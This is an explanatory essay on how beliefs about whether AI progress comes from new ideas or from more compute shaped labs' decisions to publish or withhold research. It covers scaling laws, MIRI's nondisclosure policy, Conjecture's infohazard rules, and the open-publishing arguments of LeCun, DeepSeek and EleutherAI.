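# How beliefs about insight versus scale shaped what AI labs publish and keep secret

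## What labs can publish or withhold, and why the source of progress matters

AI labs have to decide how much of their research to make public. In the 2010s the large labs published a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Their publishing habits have since changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published one chart of its models' progress in training. Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcomed the chart on behalf of the rival lab Anthropic and remarked that labs "rarely share this kind of data".

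People inside the labs have often explained decisions to publish or withhold research by what they believe drives AI progress. Some researchers think new ideas are the bottleneck, while others think most progress comes from more computing power, or "compute". Researchers have used each belief to defend both publishing and withholding, although one might expect people who prize ideas to guard them and people who trust in compute to give ideas away. The labs also had competitors to beat and staff to hire, so it is hard to tell whether these beliefs affected their decisions.

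### What a lab can release

A lab can be open about some things and closed about others. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a lab's goals and forecasts. Technical information varies in how much work it saves a rival.

Publishing an idea spares other labs the work of finding it, including the experiments that failed. The best-known case is the transformer, a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the transformer could match a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. Once the design was public, any lab could use it, and it still worked as well for Google as before.

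Reproducing a model from a paper takes a lot of work, which a lab can reduce by publishing its training recipe, code or data. A training recipe consists of the model's architecture, its settings, the preparation of its data and the training procedure. Finding good settings requires trial runs, which cost money. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, chose settings for its 20-billion-parameter language model by following those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, its 2020 model, because running its own search was not feasible. Published code saves a rival the programming and debugging. Krakovna thought code more dangerous to share than papers or data because researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone. Published data saves a rival the work of collecting it, cleaning it and removing duplicates.

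Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model has learned. Whoever holds them can run and modify the model without paying for any of the training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) stresses that publishing weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. Weights do not include the training method, though, so they are more useful for working with the existing model than for training a better one. A lab can instead keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model's answers, which lets it watch for abuse and cut people off. In a staged release, a lab starts with smaller or more restricted versions and releases larger or less restricted ones later.

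Simply learning that something works removes a rival's doubt about whether to spend money on it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that traced how models like GPT-3 spread, judged that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build one. But they did not seem to appreciate how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. If that is right, OpenAI gave away something valuable just by announcing its result.

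OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the 2026 chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* without describing the methods behind it. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) and found that the error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A competitor who reads this learns that a large gain is possible, and roughly how large, but has to work out the method on its own.

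A lab can publish an idea and still try to stop others from using it, because a patent discloses an idea and reserves its use for the owner. Trade secret law, by contrast, protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

### Insight view, scale view

The insight view is that new ideas are the main limit on AI progress. If that is right, a lab without the right idea cannot make up for it by buying more computers, and a small group with the idea might overtake a rich one. The scale view is that progress comes mainly from training known kinds of model with more computation and data, which would give the advantage to whoever can pay for the largest training runs. Most researchers hold some mixture of the two views and disagree about the proportions.

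The scale view gained much of its authority from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. When data was plentiful and they chose the model size well for the compute available, the loss followed a simple power law:

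L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C_c is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or about 0.97. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89, and halving it would take about a million times the compute, if the curve held that far. But the improvement was smooth and predictable over many orders of magnitude, which is useful to know before paying for an expensive training run. Design details mattered little by comparison. A model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers.

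The formula from Kaplan and colleagues is weaker support for the scale view than it may appear. They varied the shape of a transformer, which was itself a recent idea, so the formula gives the return to compute for one family of methods and can't predict what another might achieve. The textbook version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also adds a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that researchers still debate why the pattern holds at all, so anyone who extends the curve relies more on past regularity than on theory. Knowing that loss will fall also isn't enough to predict which new abilities will come with it.

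To compare ideas with compute one needs a common unit. Hernandez and Brown supplied one by holding performance fixed and asking how much computation it takes to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a method yields per unit of training compute. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an idea cuts the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the algorithmic efficiency relative to some fixed older method:

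effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to the older method

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations, using a method three times as efficient as the old one. The model should match one trained the old way with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is its effective compute. If 10^25 operations cost $100 million, a rival using the old method would have to spend $300 million to match it. An employee who explained the method to that rival in a single conversation would save it $200 million on one training run.

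Gains from more compute and from better algorithms multiply. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest experiments with a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. They also thought it probably understated the contribution of ideas, since an efficiency ratio only covers tasks that an older system could already do. When an idea makes a task possible for the first time, there may be no sensible figure for how much compute the old method would have needed.

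The effects of insight and scale are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, so an idea that cuts a large lab's compute needs by a factor of three may cut a university's by much less. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, but such an estimate is therefore an average over very different users.

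### Two beliefs, two policies

Each belief supports an argument for publishing and an argument for withholding.

| | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Insight view** | The next important idea could come from anyone, so open exchange finds it sooner and makes it harder for one group to own it. | One idea may be all that a careless developer lacks, so publishing it could give away the dangerous part. |
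| **Scale view** | Few organisations can afford the computers, so most readers could not build a dangerous system from a published idea. | A rival that already has the computers can turn an efficiency idea into a stronger model at once, so publishing it gives away the lead. |

A lab's publication policy depends on its beliefs about the world outside the lab, starting with who is dangerous, as well as on its beliefs about insight and scale. Someone who holds the scale view and worries about terrorists or lone hackers can publish ideas fairly calmly, because those people are unlikely to be able to afford the computers needed to use them. The expense is no reassurance if they worry about a hostile government or a reckless company with its own data centres. Bostrom's main concern was a close race between capable developers. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computers and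 data separate the contenders, and more of them will be near the front. A leader who needed six more months to make a system safe might then lose the lead by taking that time.

Bostrom also showed that openness can shift power in opposite directions depending on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, sharing algorithms leaves influence with those who can buy the most computers, largely existing governments and rich companies. If there is enough hardware and only a final idea is missing, sharing all the earlier work improves a small group's chance of supplying that idea.

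The benefit of withholding an idea also depends on how soon other labs would have it anyway. A lab might gain a lead of only a few months if three others will find the idea by the summer, but years if nobody else is close. Pilz and colleagues add that an efficiency gain available to everyone both lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance and raises the level that each budget can reach. The richest developers therefore tend to stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier level. Someone who fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, should worry about the falling cost. For someone who mainly cares which lab is in front, sharing changes less than one would think, unless the leader could have kept the gain to itself.

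A lab that hides its methods from rivals may also hide them from the people who assess its safety. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen that evidence, but other readers have to rely on its judgment. How much that matters depends on how far they trust a single assessor, whether they hold the insight view or the scale view.

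### Belief or commercial motive

A less flattering explanation is that competition, recruitment and fear of misuse drove what the labs published, and the beliefs about progress came afterwards as justification.

It is plausible because ordinary business motives would produce much of the same behaviour. Talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom pointed out that this gives a lab a reason for openness "quite independent of any altruistic concern". A lab may also give away whatever increases demand for what it sells. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, released the code for training its Megatron language model but kept the trained weights. A new lab with no product and many vacancies would publish freely, then publish less once it had customers and something to protect. From outside, this would look the same as a sincere change of mind about where progress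 comes from. Fear of misuse is a different and often creditable motive, but a lab can worry about fraud or propaganda without having any opinion on whether progress comes from ideas or compute.

Three kinds of evidence can help to tell these explanations apart: private statements, timing, and decisions that cost the lab money.

Private statements sometimes include reasons that a press release would leave out. During a public dispute with co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) released a January 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer. OpenAI's post cut the sentence off there. VentureBeat quoted the rest, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Competition came up even earlier. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's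 chief executive, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", in an email preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. These emails also deserve some caution, because their writers were trying to persuade each other and OpenAI chose which ones to release while it was fighting a lawsuit.

A belief adopted after a decision cannot have caused it. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017, a year after Sutskever's email, that advanced AI would need vast amounts of compute. That realisation may have influenced when and how OpenAI became less open, but it was already willing to do so.

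Decisions that put a lab at a disadvantage are the best evidence, if one can establish how large the disadvantage is. Pachocki acknowledged that the 2026 chart "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" and argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepted that publishing it put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. It may have, but a company whose progress has just sped up sevenfold also gains something from showing the chart, and Anthropic published its own curve within two weeks. The net disadvantage is what matters, and outsiders can rarely calculate it.

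A lab's decision isn't evidence of its motive when belief and profit favor the same choice. Anthropic's redactions are an example, because a lab that sincerely feared a faster race would withhold whatever might accelerate other developers, and so would one that simply wanted to stay ahead of them.

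## The case that ideas are the dangerous part and should be withheld

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced that it would keep most of its research private. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend. Soares (2018), its executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

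MIRI had no product and no customers, so the usual commercial reasons for secrecy mostly didn't apply. It is therefore a fairly good example of what people do when they really believe that AI progress depends on new ideas and that the wrong people might use them.

### What MIRI was looking for

MIRI's leaders thought that nobody understood concepts such as "optimization" well enough to build a powerful AI safely. Soares called the remedy "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can avoid this confusion by learning concepts later mathematicians worked out. A good concept is easy to pass on even though it is hard to find, so a dangerous one will be difficult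 to contain.

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making repeated small corrections. The new methods were meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and direct. They did not have to be faster or more efficient, and Soares said they would not be classifying images any time soon. MIRI was betting that the right idea could improve safety in a way that larger training runs could not.

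### How a safety idea could make AI more capable

Soares worried mainly that an idea about controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He explained this worry with two pieces of mathematics.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers normally work with single rounded numbers, and the rounding errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead, so the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is given as between 1.97 and 2.03. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. It only guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. Soares wrote that if MIRI's discoveries turned out to be like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

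The second is probability theory. It can't recognise a cat by itself, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. But it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to reason about their algorithms. A theory of how to direct an AI might similarly suggest new ways to build one. Soares was much less sure that publishing this kind of discovery would do any good.

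Soares also thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a discovery was, since the ideas that follow from it might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favored caution and "potentially very long delays". MIRI could always release a result later, or share it only with other safety groups, but it could not take back a publication. He accepted that delay has drawbacks too, because others get less time to build on the work and may waste effort rediscovering it.

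It is hard to know how far to take this argument, because almost any deep piece of mathematics might contribute to AI eventually, and Soares gave no estimate of how likely MIRI's work was to do so. He said he was describing his own reasoning rather than trying to convince everyone to make the same decision.

Soares said the worry would matter less if existing deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. A new theory would then have little time to influence how anyone built AGI, and most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. This ties the policy to the insight view, because the danger Soares described is greatest if important ideas remain to be found and there are years to develop them. People at MIRI disagreed about how long AGI would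 take, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

### Thinking in private

Soares's other reasons were about getting research done. He reported that MIRI's researchers flinched away from new ideas when they had not yet worked out whether the ideas could be dangerous. Researchers said they could think more freely when MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a tedious approval process. The new policy let them have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. Soares thought this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

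This is plausible, though the evidence is researchers' own reports of how they felt, and MIRI had helped to create the inhibition. Mathematicians who had never heard that a theorem might contribute to human extinction would presumably not need secrecy to think about it freely.

Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could explain it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few equations, and most scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for those. In Soares's experience, even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had written them, and explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them.

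This reason is in some tension with the fear of helping AI developers. If sympathetic readers couldn't do much with MIRI's rough ideas, a busy engineer at Google probably couldn't either. The two reasons fit together better if this one applies to early work and the fear applies to finished work, but then the early work was mostly safe to publish and just not worth writing up.

### Yudkowsky's argument about lead time

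MIRI had been cautious about publishing for years before the policy. In 2016 it developed logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Although the theory had no practical engineering use, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether it was safe to release.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, made a harsher case for secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017. One of his requirements for a trustworthy AGI project was "research closure", the ability to stop code and ideas from getting out by default. He expected the first successful project to spend at least a year with a system it could not yet safely use for anything important. Anyone else who obtained the code in that year could remove the safeguards and run it at full power. He guessed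 that leaking only the key ideas and design lessons would let another group build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour.

Yudkowsky thought secrecy protected the time a careful developer would need to finish its safety work, which is also why the founding of OpenAI made him so angry. He believed that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to build a large lead until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". But a long lead would have made DeepMind safer only if it had used the time well, and in the same document Yudkowsky rated its understanding of alignment as badly inadequate.

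By 2021 he was describing the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers used up by publishing for status and better pay. He wanted labs to promote people who made discoveries and kept quiet about them. He also admitted that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system with general abilities could be, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. That was a big step towards the scale view, but he was no less keen on secrecy. He thought that if a lab waited to close until its system was obviously going to reach AGI, nearly everything a rival needed would already be public, and the rival might be only three months behind. His version of the argument can therefore hold without the insight view, as long as published ideas still save competitors some time.

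### Stricter rules at Conjecture, and a call for silence

Conjecture, an alignment company with roots in the EleutherAI collective, turned these concerns into rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, dealt with "infohazards", here meaning information that would bring AGI sooner. The policy covered code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. It even covered Conjecture's interest in a technique from the public literature, since revealing that interest might draw other people's attention to the technique.

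Every project was secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while whole groups could know about a private one. The reason for such short lists was arithmetic. If each person has probability p of keeping every secret, and people slip independently of one another, the chance that all 30 people in a company keep them is

p^30

If each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. So a secret shared with everyone at a company will probably leak, even if the employees are quite reliable.

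The rules made it much easier to impose secrecy than to lift it. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator, Conjecture's chief executive, had to justify a refusal. Members of a private project could publish it only if they all agreed and then persuaded a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture knew that this could have drawbacks. Its list of considerations included the remark that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are valuable only if people share them.

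MIRI was afraid that a new theory of intelligence might open a new route to AGI. Conjecture, by contrast, mostly listed compute multipliers for the neural networks that everyone was already training. A person with the scale view could worry about those just as much.

Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, went further in 2024 and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argued that far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe. Few possible designs are safe, so most knowledge that helps someone build a safe one will also help others build an unsafe one. Leake therefore wanted researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and thought the answer was almost always no. Researchers could still discuss ideas privately with colleagues they trusted, but Leake thought anyone without such colleagues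 should keep their ideas to themselves.

Critics thought Leake greatly overrated the ideas, because AI labs already have more proposals than they can test and tend to ignore new ones that arrive without experiments. Labs lack knowledge of which proposals work, and a blog post rarely supplies it. One critic calculated that if there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and they are about equally good, capabilities would advance at most about 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched to working on them. If secrecy made safety researchers half as productive, safety research would lose half its speed. On these numbers, secrecy does far more harm than good. The calculation assumes that ideas from safety research are no more useful to capabilities than capabilities researchers' own ideas, which people who favour secrecy dispute.

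### What secrecy cost MIRI

MIRI expected the policy to have significant drawbacks, which Soares listed in the announcement. It would be harder to find and assess new researchers, outside scientists would give less useful feedback, and donors would have less research to evaluate. MIRI would also do less to speed up other people's research, though Soares wasn't very worried about that.

An organisation that accepts such drawbacks probably believes what it says about the danger. But Soares also explained that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and cared less about outreach, so it could act on a belief it already held.

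The predicted shortage of money did not really happen. Two years into the policy, MIRI (2020) listed $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others that year. MIRI was comfortable enough to skip its winter fundraiser. But more than four-fifths of the money came from the two institutions, so it is weak evidence of whether ordinary donors would pay for research they couldn't see.

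Some people were unhappy with MIRI's secrecy. Donors can't tell whether a charity that publishes nothing is guarding an important discovery or has nothing to publish. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called the secrecy understandable but said that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had failed. MIRI's defenders answered that hardly anyone had checked its work when it was public. That is largely true, but Open Philanthropy was an important exception. It had serious doubts about MIRI's research but made a substantial grant after the logical induction paper impressed it, which could not have happened if MIRI had kept the result secret.

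Secrecy affected people inside MIRI as well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that staff were told not even to ask each other what they were working on. An executive was supposed to put people with similar projects in touch. She was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question might bring AI sooner. She left in 2017, so parts of MIRI were already very secretive before the 2018 announcement. Abram Demski, who worked there much longer, still thought when he left that some research should be highly secret, but in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* he described feeling "somewhat burned-out" about doing that kind of research.

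Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI project in 2022. His team avoided sharing ideas that came from Soares, for fear that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa later guessed that there was a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50% if they talked to lots of people without publishing. These guesses imply a risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so caution reduced the risk by about five percentage points. During the project he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the reduction about 16 points. Kwa stressed that all the numbers were very rough, and concluded that the team "should have shared more". Soares replied that he had only ever thought it possible that some of his ideas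 could speed up capabilities, and that most ideas don't work. He added that he had left decisions about sharing to the team's leader.

### The research fails

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might come.

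The failure is very weak evidence about whether the ideas were dangerous. Soares had been worried about what would happen if the research succeeded, and a theory that doesn't work is unlikely to help anyone build AGI. The research might also have failed in public, because a small staff was trying to replace the foundations of machine learning, and most such attempts would fail.

It counts somewhat more against the claim that secrecy would help MIRI work faster. Soares had expected "a significant net speed-up", and two years later he gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping. The work might have gone even more slowly in the open. But outside critics might have found any flaw in the theory sooner, and MIRI had made it very hard for them to look.

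Publishing would have made the biggest difference after the failure. Researchers who read about a dead end can avoid repeating it, and one of them might see a way around the obstacle. But MIRI's announcement did not describe the obstacle in technical detail. When the policy began, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that it would be useful partly because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences of such a step. The community learned that a research group could survive for years without publishing most of its work, but it could not learn which of Soares's three explanations was right.

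In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it wanted to explain the danger to as many people as possible. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also persuaded some MIRI staff that world-destroying AI might need few or no new algorithms. If they were right, then by Soares's own reasoning in 2018, this was the situation in which MIRI's ideas were least likely to have helped anyone build AGI.

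## Two cases for publishing: ideas come from everywhere, and compute keeps most people out

Yann LeCun is as sure as MIRI was that progress in AI depends on new ideas, but he thinks researchers should publish them. LeCun won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013. He was the founding director of its research lab, FAIR, as Fortune (2025) reported when he was about to leave.

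EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that set out to copy GPT-3, defended openness based on nearly the opposite belief. Its members took seriously the possibility that existing methods, given more compute, would lead to very powerful AI without any radically new insight. They thought secrecy greatly hindered researchers who couldn't afford that compute while doing little to stop those who could.

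### LeCun's argument

LeCun thinks large language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. But at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said they are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). He instead wants to build "world models", which Smith (2025) describes as systems that understand physics and have a lasting memory.

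He also thinks the big labs are badly placed to find an alternative, because they poach the same engineers from one another and chase the same benchmarks, and none of them can risk trying something different. If he is right, the missing idea could easily come from outside them, and outsiders can work on it only if they know what others have already found. "Nobody has a monopoly on good ideas," he said on the Big Technology Podcast, adding that open source recruits talent from all over the world.

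FAIR worked this way for years. It published papers and code, including PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta's competitors also use to build neural networks. When a company gives away its tools, outsiders improve them and the company gets job applicants who already know how to use them, so PyTorch probably helped Meta whether or not LeCun was right about where ideas come from.

MIRI and LeCun differ mainly about danger. Soares worried that a new idea might be what a careless developer was missing. LeCun expects human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years, and he thinks people greatly overstate the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. His main fear is that a few companies will control what everyone reads. He called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Someone with that fear would want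 to publish even if MIRI were right that a single idea could matter enormously, because otherwise one company would own it.

LeCun has other arguments for openness that don't depend on the insight view. In a speech transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he told a United Nations audience that most countries lack the money or the talent to build their own language models. He wants them to train one together through his Project Tapestry, in which each participant would keep its data to itself and share only the numbers its copy of the model had learned. This argument rests on the cost of compute, so it would be stronger if the scale view were true.

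In the same speech, LeCun compared restrictions on AI to attempts to limit the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison fits his view of language models, which he thinks mostly store and spread knowledge that people already have. It fits world models less well. LeCun now wants to build machines that can plan and act in the physical world, and such machines are not much like books.

### Liang's argument that secrets don't last

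Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has a more businesslike reason to publish. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model with a new design for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the words before it. The design cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. When an interviewer asked that July whether others would simply copy it, Liang replied that in the face of disruptive technology "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). DeepSeek's R1 later beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, which is some evidence for his view.

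Liang thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate. The attention design began with one young researcher's personal interest, and a group then spent months getting it to work. A rival can learn the design from the paper, but it doesn't get the people who will come up with the next one. Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that it earned the company respect and gave its researchers a sense of accomplishment.

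But a temporary advantage, such as selling a better model for six months, can still earn a company a great deal. In the same interview, Liang said that technology has no secrets but that copying takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia, which has a wide lead even though its chips are in theory easy to replicate. If copying is slow even when nothing is secret, secrecy should make it slower and prolong the advantage.

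Liang's views support both sides of the argument about insight and scale. He told investors in May 2026 that larger models are certainly better and that only a lack of compute had stopped DeepSeek from building them. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of the investors confirmed it was genuine. But Liang also said that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. In The Lowdown's translation, he compared it to a lucky dip in which "anyone can reach in".

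For a company in DeepSeek's position, the two beliefs support each other. Liang valued ideas because he could not buy enough compute. He explained that when compute is limited, a more efficient method lets a lab train a larger model.

### Rivals can read the papers too

One objection to publishing is that it helps rich competitors as well as clever outsiders. When DeepSeek described its 2024 model, a former OpenAI employee, Andrew Carr, applied the model's training setup to his own models. LeCun's talented stranger and a lab with a hundred thousand chips can download the same paper, but the lab can do much more with it.

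Liang's own figures show how much this could matter. He reckoned that DeepSeek was chasing the American labs with about a twentieth of their compute. Suppose it finds an idea with a compute multiplier of four. If it keeps the idea secret, its American rival has only five times its effective compute:

20 / 4 = 5

Once both labs use the idea, the rival again has 20 times as much effective compute. DeepSeek's models are still better than they were, but so are the rival's, and DeepSeek is as far behind as it was before. It may end up even further behind if the idea works better in larger training runs, as some efficiency gains do.

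Liang was not worried, at least about companies that might run DeepSeek's models themselves. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he thought small start-ups lacked the resources and the will to do frontier research, while large companies had the resources but were badly organised for it. He placed DeepSeek at the "sweet point" between them. This plausibly explains why a large company might not copy DeepSeek's whole way of working, but it is less convincing for a single technique, which a few engineers could test in a week or two.

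A lab that is behind also has less to lose from publishing. Liang depended on decades of published work, including Google's transformer, and he said in 2024 that China should start contributing to such research instead of freeriding on it. If every lab published, DeepSeek would probably receive more useful ideas than it gave away. A leading lab would expect the reverse, so one might predict that labs will favor open science when they are behind.

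### EleutherAI's argument from compute

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper but kept its weights private. In 2021 EleutherAI explained why it planned to build a similar model and give it away.

EleutherAI thought that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". Any well-funded organisation could then spend the money to repeat the result, and several already had. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm from such technologies. If those actors are also the ones with money, keeping the weights secret mainly stops people who would have done little harm.

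Most safety researchers, however, could not afford to train a large model. They needed one to study abilities that appear only in large models, and they needed its weights for interpretability research, which examines a model's insides to work out how it produces its answers. Leahy told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 would become cheap commodities whatever EleutherAI did, and that the group could at most affect whether academics got to study them. Stella Biderman, another leading member, later told the US Senate that the founders had thought OpenAI's decision stifled research on the technology's limitations and biases.

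Two larger releases in 2022 came with similar explanations. Meta's researchers gave outsiders access to OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, and wrote that restricted access had held back work on bias, toxicity and robustness. BigScience, an international research collaboration that included EleutherAI members, released BLOOM. It said that academics, nonprofits and smaller companies found it hard to create, study or use large language models because only a few industrial labs had the resources and the rights. Although Meta's chief AI scientist thought language models were a dead end, the company defended openness on the grounds that they were important and expensive.

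These releases probably did little for the leading labs. OPT-175B appeared about two years after GPT-3, and by then Google and DeepMind had built better models. But ideas and data did pass from poorly funded groups to rich ones. EleutherAI's unfunded volunteers had assembled the Pile, a large collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT.

This argument depends heavily on EleutherAI's guess about the worst 1%, for which it gave no evidence. The guess is easier to believe about states than about fraud, where thousands of people with modest budgets might each do some harm. EleutherAI answered that troll farms were already cheap and that society needed defences against false and manipulative text, whoever wrote it. That is reasonable, but defences take time to build, and a delay might have provided some of that time.

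EleutherAI also argued in its post that if a "bunch of random volunteers" with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could. This is a good reason to think secrecy is futile, but it also weakens the hope that the expense of compute will keep dangerous people out.

### When the barrier falls

The argument that compute keeps most people out supports publishing methods much better than it supports publishing weights, because anyone who has the weights doesn't have to pay for training. EleutherAI therefore couldn't justify giving away a finished model by the expense of training alone, and also needed the model to be fairly harmless.

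EleutherAI accepted this. It pointed out that GPT-3 had been in use for some time without any catastrophe, so another model of that size was unlikely to cause one. It would not release a vastly larger model, with perhaps a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Its policy was to release copies of models whose dangers were already fairly well known.

Even for methods, the protection that high compute costs provide is temporary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $5 million to train would cost about $28,000 to match five years later, before counting any fall in chip prices. A lab that publishes a method because only ten organisations can afford to use it has to consider who will be able to afford it later, since it can't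 withdraw the paper then.

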